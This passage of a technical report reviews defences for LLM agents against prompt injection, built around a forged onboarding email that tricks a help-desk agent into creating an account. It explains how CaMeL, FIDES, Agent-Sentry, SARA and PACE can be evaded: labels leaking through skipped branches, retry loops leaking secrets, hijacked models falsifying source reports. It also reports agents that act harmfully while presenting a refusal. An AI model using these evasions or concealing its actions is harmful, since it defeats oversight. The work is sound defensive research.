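Exact matching works well for an account ID or an address that the agent copies unchanged, but it fails if the email spells out an address in words and the agent converts it into the usual form. It can also match a value to the wrong source, which is just as serious. The administrator role appears word for word in the onboarding procedure, so exact matching would label it trusted even though the email influenced the agent's choice. An attacker could exploit this by asking for things that company documents already mention.

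To trace each argument's origin, Fan and colleagues used exact matching, rules for common transformations, and a language model for unclear cases. On 20 real MCP tools, this method identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time. It assigned the less trusted label when the origin was uncertain or the argument carried authority. As a result, many of its errors would block legitimate work rather than let an attack through.

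*Ghost in the Agent* goes further, but its system runs only after the agent has finished. The system searches the log for passages with similar meanings, which catches paraphrases. If it finds none, it removes or changes the outside text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. On the paper's own benchmark, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. This could help an investigator connect an unexplained account to an email, but it would not stop `create_user` from running.

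Asking the model for its sources takes the least work. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds two required fields to every argument, where the model enters the value's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. The model may recognise a paraphrase that exact matching would miss. But planted text that can make the model call `create_user` can presumably also make it enter the technician as the source. Sequeira and colleagues therefore describe the reports as "not fully trusted on their own" and combine them with other checks.

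Hiding content from the planning model removes the need to track values through it. In Costa and colleagues' system, when a result would raise the label of the agent's context, the software stores the result and shows the agent only a name such as `#read_mail_0`. The agent can pass that name to another tool, and the software inserts the real value with its original label. A separate model without tools can extract specific details from the hidden text. Its answers become new hidden values, which stay untrusted.

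The help desk's agent would then handle an onboarding request without reading it. It would have the separate model extract a name, start date and address, pass the three references to the endorsement code, and call `create_user` with the result. A planted instruction could corrupt the extracted details, but the comparison with the personnel system would detect the corruption, and the instruction would never reach the model that chooses the calls.

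When a request doesn't fit this pattern, the agent has to open the hidden text, which makes the agent's context untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues make their agent explain why it needs to look and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. If it opens one hidden value without an endorsement, the software reveals all the others, since hiding them no longer preserves any of the agent's freedom to act. At the help desk, the request would then go to a technician, who can look up the contractor directly in the personnel system.

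## How well provenance systems work

In published tests, provenance systems stop nearly all planted instructions, but they also block some legitimate work. Much of their success comes from comparing each tool call with the user's request, or with a plan based on it. The call to create the false contractor's account could pass that comparison, because the technician did ask the agent to create accounts.

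### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which builds on the dual-LLM pattern. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts any details the program needs from emails or files. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value by its source, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

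CaMeL has two defences. The program already exists when the agent reads planted text, so the text can't add calls to it, and the policies can refuse a call whose arguments came from a source they don't allow. Garby and colleagues measured the two defences separately by running CaMeL with its policies off and on. They combined AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks and aimed to run each combination three times. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a call or file that the program for the user's task would never include, such as a payment during a summary of recent transactions.

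Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. The policies also cut the number of benign runs that reached the right result by almost half, from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5.

Two of the five successes show how a fixed plan can fail. The user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, and the model wrote a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose which tools the agent called, even though the program never changed.

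*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports larger tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that depend more on what the agent finds along the way. With CaMeL, between 0.11% and 0.28% of attacks succeeded, but agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate fell from 72.5% to 40.9% on AgentDojo and from 65.0% to 25.3% on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell by 16 percentage points on AgentDojo and 30 on AgentDyn. Both models are old, and a stronger one might write better programs, but no model can plan steps in advance if they depend on information missing from the request.

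### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues also examined CaMeL's interpreter and found ways for values to lose their labels. In one, a program starts with two flags, both set to "yes" and labelled public. If a customer's balance is above a threshold, the program sets the first flag to "no". If the first flag is still "yes", the program then sets the second flag to "no". The second flag therefore ends as "yes" exactly when the balance is above the threshold.

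CaMeL doesn't update labels for assignments that the program skips, so the second flag stays public in both cases, even though it reveals whether the balance is high. The program can then use that flag to decide whether to email an outsider, and no policy check will fail.

Another gap is the retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary Python code without provenance labels asks the model for a new program. Whether a policy blocked the failed program may depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit, and unlimited retries can leak the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, but provides no formal guarantee.

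A third fault, which matters more to the help desk, is that inserting an untrusted value into text made the result trusted. If the agent built a login that way from the name in a stranger's email, the login would pass a check it should fail.

These faults are in one implementation, not in labelling itself, and Garby and colleagues say their point isn't that anyone built CaMeL carelessly. An outsider would struggle to exploit the two flags because the planning model writes the program before reading any outside text. The text fault is easier to trigger because benign programs routinely insert values into text.

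Garby and colleagues' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every step passes labels on. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted results in any LLMbda program unless the program contains an explicit endorsement. The proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent, but it assumes that developers label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks.

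Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 banking runs without attacks when using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the planning model write endorsements into its programs. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 runs with endorsements and 30 without them.

Across three models, attacks against Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The program had endorsed the file before anyone knew what it contained. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same case in their own tests and said that CaMeL does not try to prevent it. The false onboarding request is also this kind of attack, since the user has asked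 the agent to act on a document that turns out to be false.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels values and hides untrusted content behind references. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose its next call after seeing the last result. Costa and colleagues proved a guarantee for this one loop that holds with any set of tools, whereas CaMeL has no comparable proof.

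Garby and colleagues object that FIDES relaxes its secrecy rules in ways that are hard to audit. FIDES doesn't track secrets that influence which branch the agent takes. It also has an option to accept short answers, such as yes or no, and a reviewer can't tell from the run whether a value let through this way was an intended exception or a leak. Costa and colleagues chose these exceptions openly and left the short-answer option off in their own tests. The missing branch tracking concerns secrets, so it matters more for `send_mail` than for `create_user`.

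In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran FIDES to compare it with their own system. On PASB, a benchmark for personal assistants with memory, FIDES completed about 99% of benign tasks. With the model Qwen-3.8-27B, it stopped every attack in the two groups aimed at reading the agent's memory, but 27.5% and 40% of attacks succeeded in the two groups aimed at changing it.

On WASP, a set of web tasks, FIDES with the same model completed no legitimate tasks. Attacks planted in web addresses succeeded 40.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for an undefended agent. These results probably mean that FIDES was badly adapted to the benchmark, so they are weak evidence about FIDES itself.

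### Agent-Sentry

CaMeL and FIDES need someone to write policies. Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira, Iqbal and their colleagues published in March 2026, instead learns from records of an agent's earlier legitimate runs. It turns each run into a graph showing which tools ran and where each argument came from.

A classifier compares each new call with these graphs and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, ordinary software checks whether the sensitive arguments are familiar and come from trusted sources. If the call is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request, using a short excerpt of any outside text involved.

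On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that had succeeded against the undefended agent and allowed about 95% of benign runs. The 94.3% is a share of those successful injections, not of all attempted attacks. If 20% of attacks succeed without a defence, about 1.1% of all attacks would still succeed with Agent-Sentry.

Sequeira and Iqbal also built a benchmark with about 30 times as many user requests. Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of the attacks in it and kept up to 96.4% of utility. More of these requests state the sensitive details directly instead of telling the agent to find them in an email or file. That makes the sources easier to judge than they are in the technician's request to clear the onboarding mail.

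The main criticism is that the graph relies on the agent to report where its arguments came from, and a hijacked model could falsify those reports. Adding other checks helps only partly, because the classifier uses the reports as input and the check for trusted sources depends on knowing the source. The last check compares the tool call with the request, so it protects somewhat against a false report.

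Agent-Sentry also doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's answer, such as a summary with a fraudulent link, and it isn't designed to resolve ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

### Separating a suggestion from permission

In August 2026, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* introduced SARA, which lets outside text suggest a tool call, but only the user's request can authorize it. A separate model checks each tool result, without seeing the user's request, for proposed actions that the agent's tools could carry out.

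This model treats an address that appears as contact information as ordinary data. If the text contains a request for the agent to forward a report to that address, SARA records that an outsider proposed both the forwarding and the recipient. The model doesn't classify the proposal as malicious or benign.

Once SARA finds such a proposal, it reviews every later call that would have an outside effect. The call must fit the user's goal and follow from earlier permitted calls, and each argument must have its own support in the request or in those calls. Before SARA finds a proposal, calls run without this review.

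The tests covered 8,730 attack attempts on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using four wordings for each attack. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 15.79% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.07% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 33.28% to 0.62% on AgentDojo and from 30.91% to 0.63% on AgentDyn. The completion rate for legitimate tasks was 6 to 12 percentage points lower with SARA than with the undefended agent. SARA was less effective with the small model Llama 3.1-8B, where about 1.7% of attacks still succeeded.

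Without SARA's record of the actions that outsiders had proposed, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 3.37%, compared with 15.79% for the undefended agent. Most of the reduction therefore came from comparing calls with the user's request and earlier calls, and tracking the proposals stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded. Without the record of permitted calls, attack success didn't rise, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. The agent needs that record to justify details it could learn only during the task, such as a file's identifier.

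SARA depends on models to interpret requests and recognise proposals, so it offers no formal guarantee. It also excludes attacks that supply only false data. For example, a false contact address for a supplier wouldn't trigger a review.

### How PACE checks a call

PACE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, makes its decision immediately before a tool runs, when the exact arguments are known. It works in five steps:

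1. Freeze the call's arguments so that nothing can change them during the check.
2. Compare each argument with values from earlier calls, and link any matches to their sources in a graph.
3. Search the graph for a path from an untrusted or secret value to a dangerous effect.
4. List the call's effects, using a description of the tool, and compare them with what the user's request authorises.
5. Run, change or block the call, and record what happened.

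If the third step finds a path, PACE looks for the cheapest way to cut it. It can block the whole call, or it can cut off every argument that untrusted or secret data has reached. Cutting off only some of them isn't enough, because one remaining argument leaves a path open:

```
cost of the cut = the smaller of
  the cost of blocking the call
  the total cost of cutting off every affected argument
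```

In practice, PACE almost always proposes to block the call. Removing an argument counts as a cut only if the agent would have made the call without it, and when a model chose the call, there is usually no way to know whether it would have.

In the fourth step, software converts the user's authenticated request into a permission with limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. This step doesn't depend on tracing text, and text that a model generates cannot widen the permission. The tool call must then meet nine conditions, including that the request covers every effect of the call and that the call stays within the budget.

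### The tested version and the proven one

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE, and PACE-C is the one with the formal guarantee. If the tool descriptions and labels are correct and the software carries out the chosen cut, no recorded path from an untrusted or secret value can produce a dangerous effect through that call.

All the experiments used PACE-P, which can run a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. The path from the untrusted value is still there when this happens, so the guarantee about paths no longer applies. PACE-P can also allow reversible, low-impact calls that lack authorisation, and repair a call without checking the repaired version.

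The AgentDyn records show why calls are restored. The path check proposed cutting 5,842 of 6,647 calls, or 88%. An agent that skipped all of them would do very little, since almost everything it does in such tasks depends on something it has read.

Li and colleagues tested PACE-P on eight benchmarks with three models. They made 79 comparisons with other defences, each covering one kind of attack on one model. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. In the other three, the defence with the lowest rate completed fewer honest tasks than PACE-P. Compared with no defence, PACE-P lowered utility on the full benchmarks by at most 2.92 percentage points and raised it by 8 to 14 points on WASP.

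With PACE-P, the attack success rate on AgentDojo in the worst attack group was zero for Qwen-3.8-27B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.1% for gpt-5.6-luna.

To see which parts mattered, Li and colleagues switched them on separately for 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. A third part, boundary adaptation, changes how decisions take effect at the tool and mainly reduces needless refusals. The table gives attack success and the share of honest tasks completed:

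| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks | PASB attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

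The path check stopped attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but it did so by blocking most or all of the agent's work, and it missed three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded on PASB. On each benchmark, the effect check stopped almost as many attacks or more, and it let the agent complete far more tasks. Several combinations of two parts were as secure as all three, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full system showed no additional security benefit. PACE's results therefore support comparing effects with the request more than they support tracing where arguments came from.

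The table also shows that the full system halved the share of tasks completed on these 60 AgentDyn cases, from 66.7% to 33.3%. On the whole benchmark, the same model lost less than three points. A different mix of tasks may explain the gap, but a company whose work resembles the smaller set could lose much more than three points.

### What PACE misses

PACE links a value to its source if the value reappears unchanged or in one of several standard encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this matching misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. PACE also misses effects that a tool's description leaves out, such as a second outside call that the tool makes internally. Short and common values can match by accident and make harmless calls look suspicious.

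The effect check partly makes up for this, because a planted instruction that the model has reworded still can't authorise a payment the user never requested. But if the model rewords a secret and sends it to an approved recipient, both checks may fail to detect the leak.

Some leaks contain no matching text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shares a page of real and invented private records and asks an agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete the real ones, which reveals them to the attacker. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share. A separate model, isolated from the conversation, compares each proposed output with the protected records. On a real agent with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate for this attack was 34.7% with an earlier defence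 and zero with FlowSeal. FlowSeal doesn't address planted instructions, so it would have to work alongside a system such as PACE.

### Adaptive and outside tests

Most of these results come from fixed attack texts, while a real attacker can try again after a failure. In a small test by Li and colleagues, a model rewrote an attack after seeing the agent's calls and which of PACE's conditions had failed, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11% against PACE-P.

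Li and colleagues first checked all 629 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo and found that 375 failed the authorisation condition. The other 254 passed it, although another condition might still have stopped them. All 30 attacks in the adaptive test had goals that the user's request didn't authorise, so the test left out the attacks most like the false onboarding request, whose goal is an account of the kind the technician asked for.

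Li and colleagues also cite *Adaptive evaluation of out-of-band defenses against prompt injection in LLM agents* (Narisetty and colleagues, 2026). It provides a procedure for testing defences outside the model and a small adaptive test of Progent, the system that generates per-tool policies.

The repeat tests of CaMeL and FIDES came from teams with rival systems, and their results for CaMeL disagree. On AgentDojo, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports attack success rates of 0.11% and 0.28% against CaMeL, and Garby and colleagues found no successful attacks with the policies on. Li and colleagues found 0.32% with Qwen-3.8-27B, but 28% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36% with gpt-5.6-luna in the worst attack group. Changing the model shouldn't weaken CaMeL that much, because planted text can't add calls to the program, whichever model reads it. The teams may have set up the policies or counted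 successes differently.

Li and colleagues also appear to have copied one set of figures by mistake. CaMeL's attack rates with Qwen-3.8-27B in the four PASB memory groups, and its utility, are the same five numbers given for an unrelated defence on another benchmark. The error can't change PACE's count of 62 wins and 14 ties, because PACE-P already ties with other defences at zero in those four groups.

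The table below summarises the main results. Only CaMeL and SARA faced the same tests there, so the other rows don't support a ranking.

| System | Test | Attack result | Effect on honest work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two models | 0.1% to 0.3% succeeded | 16 to 40 points fewer tasks completed | 1.7 to 2.1 times the input text |
| SARA | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two models | 0.1% to 0.6% succeeded | 6 to 12 points fewer tasks completed | 1.9 to 2.2 times the input text |
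| FIDES | PASB, three models | 0% to 65% succeeded, depending on the attack and model | Little change | An extra model for planning |
| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Blocked 94.3% of injections that had succeeded | Allowed about 95% of honest runs | Less delay than CaMeL or FIDES |
| PACE-P | Eight benchmarks, three models | 0% to 10.5% succeeded in the 79 comparisons | At most 3 points lower on full benchmarks | No published figures |

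CaMeL's and SARA's costs are for GPT-4o-mini on tasks under attack. Agent-Sentry's is Sequeira and Iqbal's own assessment.

None of these five results comes from a system in daily use at a company. Wang and colleagues also found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete provenance chain. At the help desk, that chain might run from an email to a saved file, then to another session and then to an account. They also found that few systems report keeping records that reveal tampering. Without such records, an attacker who could edit the stored labels could make a stranger's text look trusted.

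### The work of describing tools

Every system needs someone to specify which tools return outside text and which have serious effects. PACE needs the most detail, because it refuses any call whose operation or arguments have no description. It also needs someone to describe each tool's effects, set the penalty for each kind of cut and specify when removing an argument breaks a dependence. Li and colleagues prepared policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark before the final runs, so their results don't show how PACE would perform with hurried or incomplete ones.

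For an agent with eight tools, this is probably a few days' work, and much of it repeats the work of mapping possible chains. It is harder for an agent with many outside connectors, because their tools change often. Agent-Sentry reduces the work by learning from past runs, but the company must still sort its tools and make sure the recorded runs were legitimate. If an undetected attack is among them, Agent-Sentry may learn to allow it.

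### The two onboarding requests

None of these systems would separate the false contractor from the honest one by looking at sources alone, because both sets of details come from outside email. Each would need some connection to the personnel system:

| System | Both requests without personnel data | What it would need to be told |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Refused if `create_user` requires trusted arguments, otherwise allowed | To accept the details of a matching personnel entry |
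| FIDES | Refused if `create_user` requires trusted arguments, otherwise allowed | To endorse a matching entry for creating that account |
| Agent-Sentry | Probably treated alike, since the calls and sources match | That legitimate runs take the name and address from the personnel system |
| SARA | Refused, or allowed if its model reads the technician's request broadly | The approved names and addresses, as part of the user's request |
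| PACE-P | Allowed if the permission covers any new contractor, otherwise refused | That it may create accounts only for approved entries |
| PACE-C | Probably refused | The approved names and addresses, as part of the user's request |

Adding a personnel lookup is not enough for CaMeL and FIDES. The agent searches with a name from the email, so the result stays untrusted without an endorsement. With Agent-Sentry, a lookup would make the two runs look different, because only the honest contractor's details would come from the personnel system. A hijacked model could still report that the false details came from that system.

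SARA has particular difficulty with the honest request. The requester's email asks for an account, so SARA records her name and address as details that an outsider proposed. SARA doesn't accept such details just because they appear again, even in the personnel system, whose records an attacker can't change. The technician would therefore have to start with the approved list instead of the mailbox.

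The two versions of PACE would also treat her differently. In PACE-P, the path check would block the call, but the effect check could then confirm that her account matches an approved entry and restore it. PACE-C has no such step. Because the personnel lookup used a name from her email, a path would still lead from the email to `create_user`, so PACE-C would probably refuse her account even though her manager had approved it.

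## Testing the controls and watching them in use

The company can test its controls by attacking a copy of the help desk. The copy uses the same model, tools and policies, but its directory, personnel system, mailbox and shared drive contain only invented people and documents. It has no credentials for the real systems, and a test mailbox catches everything `send_mail` sends.

### The test procedure

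1. Reset the copy to a known starting state.
2. Pick a chain from the map and plant content where that chain begins.
3. Give the agent an ordinary request that leads it to read the content.
4. Compare the directory, files and outgoing mail with the starting state.
5. Reset the copy and run an honest task that needs similar calls.
6. Repeat both with other wordings, then move on to the next chain.

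The planted content carries a harmless marker, such as an invented name that appears nowhere else. If that name turns up in the directory, the tester knows which message put it there. These four tests cover the three chains that end in `assign_role` and one that sends a document out:

| Chain | Attack | Matched honest task | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` → `create_user` → `assign_role` | A stranger requests an account for an invented contractor | A contractor with an approved personnel entry requests hers | An account in the invented name |
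| `read_mail` → `assign_role` | A contractor with an ordinary account asks for an administrator role | An employee asks for a standard role listed in her entry | The administrator role on the contractor's account |
| `read_mail` → `write_file` → `read_file` → `assign_role` | An attachment gives the wrong role for a job | An attachment holds a phone list, and a later task assigns the right role | The wrong role on an account |
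| `read_mail` → `read_file` → `send_mail` | A stranger's message asks for a confidential document | A customer asks for the public printer instructions | The document in the test mailbox |

The third test needs two sessions with no reset between them, because the attachment has to last until the later task. ChainFuzzer could generate such tests automatically if it were extended to cover accounts and roles. The company also needs tests in which a dishonest user types the request, as in *STAC*.

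A failed attack is evidence that a control works only if the agent read the planted content. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,800 attacks for training agents and kept 1,040 after removing faulty ones and those the agent never encountered. They also found that success depended on how early the agent encountered the planted text and where the text appeared in a tool's result, so the tests should vary both.

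The tester also has to decide what counts as an attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) lists attacks from existing benchmarks, including several that a user might want, such as forwarding a login code to a partner or changing an account's email address. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for tasks that need information from an outsider. The outsider's text is an attack if it claims or decides something beyond their authority. If it only misstates something that is theirs to state, it is ordinary dishonesty. For example, a job applicant who exaggerates their skills is being dishonest, but one who declares that the personnel department has approved them is making an attack. By this rule the false contractor's email is an attack, since only the company can decide whom it has hired.

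*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) designs the honest task, the attacker's role and the harmful outcome together, and limits the planted content to what someone in that role would know. At the help desk, a stranger could guess that a technician handles onboarding mail but wouldn't know the exact wording of the technician's request.

### Judging by the directory

An agent's final answer is poor evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which most attacks had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that agents built with two common toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester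 who read only the refusal would conclude that the attack had failed.

The tester can check the directory for changes to accounts and roles, and the test mailbox for messages. The tester should also record calls that a control blocked. MetaPI counts an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful call, even if the call never runs. That is a fair measure of the model, but it doesn't measure whether a help desk's policy blocks the call.

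### What to measure

Each run of the tests should produce four results:

- The attack success rate leaves out attacks the agent never encountered.
- Utility is the share of honest tasks the agent completed.
- The false refusal rate is the share of honest tasks in which a control blocked a call the task needed.
- The stopping point is the first control that refused each attack, or the model itself if it never made the harmful call.

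Testers need to measure utility and false refusals separately because agents also fail benign tasks through their own mistakes. Running those tasks with every control off shows how many of the failures are unrelated to security.

The company should count false refusals per task rather than per call. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate below 5% for single turns can hide refusals that end a whole task. If a control had an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each call, an onboarding task with six calls would have a 26% chance of at least one false refusal.

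Where an attack stops matters because a good model can make a useless control look effective. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences and found that a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The attack's success rate was therefore near zero whichever defence was added. To test the controls themselves, the company can replace the model with a short script that makes the harmful calls directly. If the policy still blocks the calls, it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

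### Switching controls off

The next step is to rerun all the tests with one control switched off at a time. If more attacks succeed without a control, that control was stopping attacks the others didn't.

If removing a control changes nothing, the control may be useless, or another may be stopping the same attack. At the help desk, the personnel check and the manager's activation both stop the false contractor, so removing either one alone makes no difference. The company should also run the tests with each control on by itself. Five controls would then take 12 runs: five with one control missing, five with only one on, one with all of them on and one with none. That is far fewer than the 32 possible combinations, but it can miss effects that depend on a particular pair of controls.

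A control that stops no attacks even when tested alone should be removed, especially if it blocks legitimate work. But someone should first check that the tests include the attack it was meant to stop. For example, the daily limit of ten accounts would look useless if each test created only one account. It needs a test in which the script tries to create an eleventh account in one day.

### What zero successes prove

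If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Attempts with no success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers. PACE's adaptive test had no successes in 30 cases, which doesn't rule out a true rate of 9.5%, or a little over 11% with the more cautious two-sided interval. A single success in 30 would raise the one-sided bound to about 15%. The same arithmetic applies to honest tasks, so 30 without a false refusal don't rule out a false-refusal rate of 9%.

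The attempts have to be independent, and repeated tests often aren't. Suppose a tester writes ten emails and sends each one 30 times. If the agent always treats the same email the same way, the 300 attempts count as only ten independent ones, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Even a true success rate of 1% may be too high when an attacker can easily keep sending emails. An attacker who sent 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

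### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A fixed set contains attacks written earlier, usually against other systems, and developers may have trained or tuned their defences on those attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised the best ones. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

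These were strong attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to a filter's confidence score. AutoDojo, from June 2026, assumes something closer to an outsider's position. Its attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and has six rounds to improve. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks in both studies:

| Defence | Study | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
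|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a filter | Ma and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a filter | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts calls to a plan | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The last three rows are for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. Defences that limit calls or track where values came from generally held up better than filters, because rewording an attack doesn't change which calls they permit. But some made the agent complete fewer legitimate tasks. DRIFT lowered the share completed by 18 percentage points on the same model.

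Vague requests made attacks easier. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside content asked. A technician's request to clear the onboarding requests falls between the two, because it names the action but leaves the details to the mail. The tests should use requests as vague as the ones technicians type.

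In November 2026, MetaPI tested eight defences with attacks that a model could revise up to 12 times. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, half the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which completed 82.5% of the legitimate tasks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 33.7% of the tasks. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, kept completion at 80.4% but let 25.0% of attacks through. Wang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested was both secure and useful across all three sets of tasks. They also found that changing a step the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than adding a new one. The false contractor's request is close to the first kind of attack.

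For each chain, the help desk can let an automated attacker revise the planted message a dozen times and then give a skilled person a day to try. In one round of tests, the attacker should see only what a stranger would, such as whether a sign-in link arrives. In another, the attacker should know exactly how the controls work, as a former employee might. Since each revision depends on the previous failures, the whole series counts as one attempt in the upper-bound calculation.

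The choice of attacking model can also distort the result. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to write the attacks, only 29% succeeded, because it often refused to write them. Three other models reached at least 50%. Attacks developed on a different agent may also be weak. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. The attacker should therefore practise on the model the company uses. The fixed set of attacks is still useful for quick checks after each change to the agent, but passing them doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

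### Benchmarks in 2026

AgentDojo (2024) set the pattern for testing agents with planted instructions. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attack goals, and software checks the final state of each run. Researchers still use it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it in May 2026. But AgentDojo's user tasks average about four steps and its attacks don't adapt, so a low score on it is now weak evidence of how secure a help-desk agent is.

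Newer benchmarks have longer tasks, more realistic systems or attacks that change:

| Benchmark | Date | What it contains | How it judges an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB | February 2026 | 644 attacks that unfold over many steps, including tool chaining | A model compares the agent's calls with the expected ones |
| DTap | May 2026 | 3,876 attacks in more than 50 simulated products | Software inspects the final state |
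| AutoDojo | June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Whether the agent carries out the attacker's task |
| ToolHazard-Bench | August 2026 | 87 tasks averaging almost 16 steps, with 512 tools | Software inspects the final state |
| MetaPI | November 2026 | 183 adaptive attacks built from three ordinary benchmarks | Software checks the calls where possible, otherwise a model judges |

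The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe also continues. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held further rounds up to August 2026. They plan to use new scenarios and current models in each round, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for known attacks.

Several benchmarks cover tasks close to account administration. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, planted text turns a request to read a web page into commands that invite or remove Slack users. DTap's simulated telephone company has tools that add customer accounts and change their passwords, but its ServiceNow-style system handles customer complaints and orders, not employees' accounts. WASP includes attacks that add a long-lived login key or an access token to a GitLab account, which, like the contractor's account, would let an attacker return later. None of these benchmarks appears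 to test the whole chain from a stranger's email to an administrator account in a company directory.

Benchmarks for ordinary work do cover user administration, but they don't include attackers. *StarHarness* (2026) uses 103 IT-service tasks from the EnterpriseOps-Gym benchmark, including user management, and checks the resulting ServiceNow records with database queries. MetaPI could add attacks to tasks like these. It runs an agent on an honest task, finds the outside text the agent reads, works out an attacker's goal that fits, and then tests the attack in the original environment. Wang and colleagues haven't applied it to EnterpriseOps-Gym, but doing so would probably be the quickest way to get a public test of account creation. Models choose many of the attack goals, so a person should review them.

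Until such a benchmark exists, a company can use public scores to help choose a model, but it needs its own tests to find out whether its personnel check works.

### A log that explains each account

Once the agent is in use, the company needs to be able to start from any account and find out why it exists. That requires a log with five parts, joined by one session number:

| Part | What it records | Which system writes it |
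|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked, how they signed in and what they asked for | The help desk's sign-in page |
| Call | The tool, exact arguments, credential and time | The gateway |
| Origin | The email, file or record behind each argument, and any endorsement | The gateway |
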